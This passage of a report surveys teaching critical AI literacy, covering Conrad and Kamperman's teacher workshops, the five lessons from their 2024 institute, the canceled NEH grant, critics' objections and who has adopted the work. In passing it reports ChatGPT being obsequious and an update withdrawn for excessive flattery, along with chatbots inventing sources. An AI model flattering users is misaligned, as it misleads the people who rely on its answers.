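Companies also sell AI to teachers as a way to save time. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. Only about a third of teachers used it that often, and those who had found it useless would mostly have stopped, so the typical teacher would probably save less.

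Neil Selwyn and colleagues heard less positive accounts when they interviewed 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia. The teachers described checking, repairing and sometimes completely redoing what AI had produced for them. Interviews like these can't measure how many hours a tool saves or adds, but they reveal work that estimates of those hours could easily leave out.

Conrad's doubts are more about how the time AI is supposed to save will be used. She and Kamperman ask whether administrators will give teachers more courses to prepare, and whether so many quizzes and handouts will leave students with less to do for themselves. They suggest that in some classes, teaching students to take notes might be better than making another slide deck. Conrad also worries that sellers present lesson materials as what matters in teaching, at the expense of the relationship between teacher and student.

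Li and colleagues quote an instructor who noticed fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits to office hours. Handling fewer emails clearly saves time, but the drop in visits could be a loss, depending on why students used to come.

Kamperman nevertheless recommends AI for some chores. He told the University of Kansas that it is good at rubrics and at matching a lesson plan to state standards, where it produces "a decent draft". For lesson ideas, he thinks an ordinary web search is often as good. Critical AI literacy should produce this kind of judgment, which a teacher could only reach by trying the tools.

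### Objections from enthusiasts and critics

Conrad and Kamperman have answered the complaint that critical AI literacy dwells too much on harms, but the new trials make that complaint harder to dismiss. There was little good evidence either way in 2024, when Goodlad and Conrad called the advantages of requiring AI in class "wholly speculative." A course that promises to cover AI's opportunities should now include Li's results alongside Bastani's.

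Others say students need AI skills for work. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* argues that resistance alone can't prepare students for a world where AI is already part of communication. Conrad and Kamperman reject the idea that students must build AI into their work or "end up on the streets", but few people hold a view that extreme. The more common worry is that graduates without AI skills will lose jobs to graduates who have them.

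Sano-Franchini argues more convincingly that companies design chatbots for people without training and that graduates will be able to learn them at work. She cites a 2024 study of a business communication course in which students who worked with ChatGPT were less likely to notice and fix the weaknesses in its text. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Both results suggest that people should learn a subject before using AI for it. Jobs that involve directing and checking AI may still require practice that a general course doesn't provide, and Conrad accepts direct use of AI in fields such as data science.

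Audrey Watters, a critic and historian of educational technology, objects to the word "literacy" itself. In *Secret Agent Man*, published in Second Breakfast, she calls it "such a friendly way to frame training and branding exercises". She is criticizing a three-year deal under which Google will pay for AI training open to all six million American schoolteachers and college faculty. She thinks that talk of literacy excuses companies by blaming harm on users' ignorance, when the product is often working as designed. Doug Belshaw similarly warns on his blog, Open Thinkering, that "AI literacy" presents a problem of corporate power as a skill each person lacks.

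Conrad does not seem to have replied to Watters directly, though she and Kamperman cite Watters's history of teaching machines with approval. The Blueprint partly answers the objection, since it calls for enforceable law and for teachers to have a say in purchases. A school may still pay for a workshop on critical AI literacy and then sign the vendor's contract.

Bali came to think that critical AI literacy is not enough without care, a commitment to equity and a considered philosophy of teaching. She told Teaching in Higher Ed about teachers who adopt a classroom technique such as think-pair-share, in which students think alone before talking to a partner, but then rush the thinking. She says these teachers are unlikely to do well at redesigning an assignment in response to AI. Conrad has apparently not responded to this, but she would probably agree, since she also wants decisions about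 AI to start from the purpose of a course.

Conrad and Bali differ more over whether students need to use AI. Bali thinks people have to try it in order to criticize it well. When she asked ChatGPT directly whether some nationalities were more likely to be terrorists, its answer avoided stereotypes. But when she asked five chatbots to define terrorism and give five examples, most of the examples involved Muslims. A student who had only read about bias might never think to ask the second way. Conrad would not require students to use AI, but a teacher could run Bali's test in front of the class.

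Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes instead urge writing teachers to refuse generative AI. Their 2024 guide, quoted by Hult (2025) in *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, defines refusal as the range of ways people deliberately choose not to use it "when and where we are able to do so". Refusal is compatible with Conrad's right to decline, and it doesn't mean trying to catch students who cheat. In *Giving Voice to Generative AI Refusal in Rhetoric and Writing Studies*, Fernandes and McIntyre say that they neither police AI in their classrooms nor want to teach its use.

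In *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, Trainor contrasts critics who refuse AI with Byrd, who shares their concern that language models erase linguistic diversity. But Byrd wants writing teachers and students to publish work that will make future models' training data more representative.

Sano-Franchini also thinks that people use "critical" too loosely, so that even checking a chatbot's answers can count. For her, a critical approach has to challenge injustice in practice as well as recognize it, and she doubts that any policy of compulsory AI use could qualify. Conrad agrees about compulsion, but her definition requires only knowledge, so a teacher could learn about every harm on her list, change nothing and still satisfy it. As far as is known, Conrad has not publicly addressed this objection. Adding a duty to act would make her definition harder to satisfy with a workshop, but it would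 leave teachers less free to reach their own conclusions.

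## What did Conrad and colleagues build for teachers, and who has used it?

Since 2023, Conrad and Kamperman have run AI workshops for teachers with the National Humanities Center, a research institute in North Carolina that also trains teachers. They started with a one-day summit at the University of Kansas on June 1, 2023. They accepted about 45 people, and 35 attended from twelve high schools, seven four-year colleges and three two-year colleges.

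### The 2023 summit

In a survey beforehand, many of the teachers asked how to detect AI writing. Conrad and Kamperman recount in Thresholds in Education that they thought detectors were too risky to recommend, so they showed where chatbots fail and steered the day toward redesigning assignments.

In *AI, Digital Literacy, & Ethics Educators' Summit*, their slides for the event, Conrad and Kamperman compared a large language model to a sophisticated "autocomplete" combined with Mad Libs, the game of filling in a story's missing words. They discussed benefits at greater length than in their 2025 essay, mentioning early evidence that ChatGPT helps weaker workers most, its uses for people with dyslexia, and sample prompts such as asking a chatbot for counterarguments. They also quoted Maha Bali, who says critical AI literacy combines "the basic skill of how to use" AI with knowing when not to.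 Conrad's own definition, published a few weeks later, did not include the skill of using AI.

For the main exercise, the teachers designed an assignment in which students would summarize and analyze part of Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*. They considered three versions: a traditional one that didn't take AI into account, an "AI-aware" one that took into account that students might use it, and an "AI-enriched" one that allowed or required it. For example, the traditional version might be a take-home essay on the opening chapter. In the AI-aware version, students might annotate the chapter in class and defend their reading aloud, and in the AI-enriched version, they might correct a chatbot's summary.

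The teachers judged each version against six goals, including literary analysis, historical understanding, writing, and discussion with classmates. This is the useful part of the exercise because a version can serve one goal but not another. For example, correcting a chatbot's summary requires close reading but gives students little practice in drafting.

The one-day agenda ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., with half an hour for an introduction to language models and 75 minutes for small groups and lunch combined. Conrad and Kamperman concluded that teachers needed more than one day to rethink even a single assignment, and longer still to understand the tools well enough to criticize them. The teachers said that they had no time set aside for writing AI policies and that their schools had rarely consulted them about the few that existed.

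### The 2024 institute

Three teachers from the summit helped plan a weeklong institute at the University of Kansas, held from June 3 to 7, 2024. The organizers accepted 27 of 33 applicants, and 23 attended: 20 teachers, two librarians and an IT specialist. The Hall Family Foundation and the William T. Kemper Foundation paid for the institute. Some school districts in the area had openly adopted AI platforms and others had banned them, according to University of Kansas News' *Professors collaborate with National Humanities Center* (2024).

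Each day began with a talk and a discussion. Aarthi Vadde of Duke spoke about AI and literature, James Basham of Kansas about accessibility, Antonio Byrd about critical digital pedagogy, and Jane Rosenzweig of Harvard about teaching writing. On the second afternoon, a session on harms covered labor, copyright, bias, the environment and misinformation, and offered guidelines for deciding whether to use AI. The organizers kept adding articles on ethics to a shared online board because they didn't want the subject confined to that session. They also left gaps in the schedule for walks and coffee, because the National Humanities Center had found that informal conversation did more for teachers than lectures. A few participants still wanted more time to absorb the material.

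In the first workshop, the teachers took the place of their students and worked in groups, using chatbots to produce parts of an essay on climate change, such as the background research, a thesis or an introduction. They saw how easily a student could have a chatbot do a traditional assignment. But the research often included links to sources that did not exist, and the prose was bland, or stereotyped when they asked for a particular voice. The arguments lacked originality and had little to do with local conditions. A group repeating the exercise in 2026 would probably find fewer invented links, since many chatbots now search the web, so teachers would do better to rerun it than to pass on the 2024 results.

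The next day the teachers tried Khanmigo and MagicSchool, two new AI assistants for schools. A few of their schools had already bought licenses. Conrad and Kamperman didn't know the tools well and left the session unstructured. Many teachers could see the use of quick lesson plans and quiz questions. The workshop also led to the doubts about workload and independent learning that later went into the essay.

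### Five lessons

The teachers then formed five groups, and each group made a lesson that taught about generative AI or used it. The lesson that deals most directly with AI's limits is the AI biography, for high school students and up. Its goal, taken from the International Society for Technology in Education, is for students to be able to judge the accuracy, perspective, credibility and relevance of information. Students generate a biography with free AI tools the teacher suggests, and the class compares the results and their errors. The group left the choice of subject and the method of checking to the teacher.

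A Kansas teacher might have students check what chatbots say about Gwendolyn Brooks, a poet born in Topeka and raised in Chicago. Six groups could each ask for a short biography of her, some using ChatGPT and others Gemini, and number the factual claims in it. They would look up each claim in a library reference work and mark it right, wrong or impossible to confirm. One group might find a real book with the wrong date, and another might find a quotation they can't trace.

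The groups would then compare the six biographies to see what each left out. Brooks left a major New York publisher for small Black-owned presses around 1970. A biography that omitted this could be accurate in every sentence and still describe her career poorly. Comparing the texts therefore teaches students about perspective, which fact-checking alone would not.

The number of biographies matters more as chatbots improve. Suppose a chatbot gets one claim in 50 wrong and each biography contains 20 claims. A single biography would have no errors about two times in three, so a class that checked only one might decide that the tool never makes mistakes. Six biographies would have about a 91 percent chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. The teacher could also generate the texts beforehand and hand out copies, which would respect Conrad's view that no student should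 have to use AI.

This lesson covers AI's limits and possibilities well, but students would learn nothing about hidden labor or who profits from the chatbot unless the teacher added those topics.

The passive voice lesson, for a community college writing course, depends more on AI. Khanmigo and MagicSchool help produce its learning objectives and activities, including skits. The critical part came about by accident, when the group noticed that MagicSchool's assistant, Raina, sometimes wrongly identified the passive voice in passages that had none. They saw that this could start a discussion of whether a chatbot knows anything. A teacher needs to know the grammar well to catch such mistakes, and the students are only just learning it.

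In the Shakespeare lesson for middle and high schools, students read difficult passages that AI has paraphrased in several dialects. One of the tools is Latimer, an app built on OpenAI's technology with additional data chosen to reflect Black and brown people's history and culture. Comparing its paraphrases with another model's could show students how training data affects a model's language. But if students go straight to the paraphrase, AI does the parsing the lesson is supposed to teach.

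The song lesson, also for high school and up, has students use MagicSchool to generate a song in the style of a particular singer. They help write a rubric and use it to judge how well the song captures the style, which requires them to look closely at genre and literary devices. One of the lesson's stated goals is to build critical AI literacy. In their description, Conrad and Kamperman don't mention the obvious ethical question of whether singers should have a say when a company's product imitates them.

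The college lesson on chatbot relationships is the most critical of the five. Students design chatbots to act as a friend, an enemy or something in between, adjust how the chatbots talk, and then present on the technology's possibilities and biases, using their transcripts as evidence. The group thought of the lesson after noticing how obsequious ChatGPT was and wondering how chatbot companies wanted people to relate to their products. Ten months later, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

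All five lessons rely on AI output, and as Conrad and Kamperman describe them, none is mainly about labor, energy or copyright. This is partly because the organizers had asked for lessons that featured or used AI. But the passive voice and Shakespeare lessons come close to the kind of training that Conrad and Kamperman criticize. In a sixth lesson, students could have traced who labeled a chatbot's training data, without using a chatbot themselves.

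### Policy and technical knowledge

The teachers on the planning committee had asked for a session on policy. Participants brought their schools' current rules, discussed what a successful policy would achieve, and chose whether to write one for a classroom, department, school or district. They worked from a list of questions in a 2023 Educause Review article. The questions included whom the policy covers, when the school will review it, whether it applies to all AI or only to systems that generate text, and what happens when someone breaks it. Another was whether using AI conflicts with the institution's mission, given AI's environmental harms and its effects on workers.

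The results ranged from statements of principle to classroom posters. Two participants used theirs as the starting point for a policy blueprint for a local school district, though Conrad and Kamperman don't say whether the district adopted it. Elizabeth Ault, who teaches English at Shawnee Mission West High School, told University of Kansas News that the week motivated her "to find my seat at that table".

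The institute's organizers admitted that it was weaker on the technical side, and none of the talks they list was devoted to how language models work. In the biography lesson, students can find errors without knowing how a model works, but they would need to know about sampling to explain why the same question produced six different biographies.

### The 2025 institutes and the canceled grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, awarded Conrad and Kamperman $218,732 in 2024 to open the institute to teachers from across the country. The University of Kansas was one of four institutions to receive this type of grant that year, according to University of Kansas News' *KU English professors awarded NEH grant for 2025 AI, digital literacy institute* (2024). Kamperman said most institutes served either schoolteachers or college faculty, and this one would bring them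 together. According to the institute's announcement, the National Humanities Center's *AI and Digital Literacy 2025*, participants would receive a stipend, practice with AI tools and discuss the tools' harms.

In April 2025 the NEH canceled more than 1,400 grants, including Conrad and Kamperman's, as part of cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In September, the University of Kansas reported that the institute had taken place there anyway. It is unclear who paid for it or how many people attended.

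Federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled on May 7, 2026 that the mass termination was unlawful and unconstitutional. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced the decision that day. McMahon also permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Kansas has received any of the money since then. The Miami Herald reported that DOGE had used ChatGPT to revoke grants that it associated with diversity programs, but there is no evidence that ChatGPT played a part in the decision on this grant.

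Conrad and Kamperman also helped lead an institute at the University of Tulsa in July 2025, with support from the company ConsumerAffairs. The National Humanities Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Literacy* describes it as open to schoolteachers in the Tulsa area, but the 16 participants listed came from seven states. Five were from Kansas and one was from Tulsa.

They have since presented their approach in *Critical AI Literacy and the Humanities*, a National Humanities Center webinar that drew on what teachers at the institutes had told them. There seems to have been no further institute in 2026. Conrad and Kamperman said the five lessons from 2024 would appear on the Center's website, which has *Humanities in Class*, a database of lessons by participants. It is not clear whether all five are there.

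### Who has used the work?

The clearest case of adoption is *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators*, from the EngageAI Institute, a research center funded by the National Science Foundation. Amendola, Bass and colleagues (2024) write that they "drew inspiration" from Conrad's Blueprint and the White House document it was modeled on. Their 14-member group listed six rights: support, agency, fairness, equitable access, advocacy and information. Agency is very close to Conrad's right to autonomy, since it lets teachers choose "whether, when, and how to use AI". The group also writes that teachers should learn about a tool's environmental impact and be able to resist adopting it.

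But Amendola and colleagues, who borrowed much of Conrad's list, don't share its skepticism. They start from teachers' wish to use AI. The first right they list for teachers is support for using it, with suitable equipment and training, while Conrad's first is a say in whether the institution buys it at all.

Kip Glazer, a member of the group and the principal of Mountain View High School in California, introduced the EngageAI document to students in the school's technology internship program. They turned it into a card game with 18 scenarios, and three of them presented it with Glazer at an education conference in 2025. A visitor from a Missouri school district asked for more information so that teachers there could use it in training. In *Learners Light the Way*, Glazer (2025) writes that the students then decided they should have a bill of rights too, and wrote one along with a second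 game. Conrad's list had included students from the start, but the EngageAI version covered only educators. Glazer doesn't mention Conrad, so the influence here is indirect.

Other institutions have cited or recommended Conrad's work, which shows only that people know of it. A list of resources for New Jersey teachers includes Rowan University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Teaching*, an online collection by Conrad and Kamperman called "Critical AI Literacy for Educators", and a recommendation of MagicSchool. The *Critical AI Literacy Institute*, a project at the City University of New York (CUNY), includes the Blueprint in a bibliography of nearly 100 works. The project also uses the term "critical AI literacy" and shares Conrad's interest in AI's ecological harms, but its bibliography includes a paper of ready-made prompts for students as well. Nothing in the project suggests that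 CUNY based it on Conrad's definition.

Conrad has also led sessions at Kansas and Kansas State, and she joined the first advisory board of the AI Pedagogy Project at Harvard's metaLAB, according to AAC&U. In Thresholds in Education, she and Kamperman mention that she advised the United Nations special rapporteur on education, who was preparing recommendations on AI. They don't say what she contributed, so this doesn't show that the UN has taken up critical AI literacy.

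The Student AI Bill of Rights of April 2026 resembles the Blueprint but has no known connection to it. Both call for notice of automated decisions and a human to appeal to, possibly because the White House document did too. Student Defense says its list came from six months of conversations with students, faculty, administrators and others, and its announcement does not mention Conrad. The last article of the student bill requires colleges to prepare students to work with AI, while Conrad would leave that to the teacher and the course.

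*AI Ain't Neutral* (Burns, 2026) describes a course at Texas Tech University that is similar in content to Conrad's work. Erin Burns, a librarian, taught critical AI literacy to 18 first-year honors students there in fall 2025. She based the course on library research skills and on data feminism, an approach to data that examines who has power and whose work goes unseen. For critical AI literacy, she cites the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest. She doesn't cite Conrad, although she cites another article from the issue of *Thresholds in Education* that published Conrad and Kamperman's essay.

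Her students compared chatbots, revised a prompt at least five times, and tested the AI features in library databases against commercial research tools. They also studied copyright, data centers in Virginia, and the Luddites, who were English textile workers who smashed machinery. In one popular exercise, pairs of students showed the class real and fake photographs with true and false stories, and the others guessed which was which. Most could spot the fake pictures but had more trouble when a real picture was paired with a false story. Group work let students who objected to chatbots take part without using them.

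Burns considers the course a success, and some students concluded that chatbots oversimplified research papers. But a few became regular users of Perplexity, an AI search engine, even after the class had discussed lawsuits accusing the company of copyright violations. Using it is compatible with critical AI literacy, but it suggests that learning about a harm may not change what people do. Burns did not test students before or after the course, and only half the students filled in the university's evaluation.

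Nobody appears to have measured how this work affects students. Conrad and Kamperman surveyed the teachers who came to the 2024 institute and call their response enthusiastic, but they give no figures and don't report whether the teachers later changed their courses. Glazer's claim that making the games deepened the students' understanding is a principal's impression. CUNY plans to study how different ways of teaching with AI affect students' understanding and critical engagement. Its researchers were giving presentations as late as April 2026 but don't seem to have published results on students yet.
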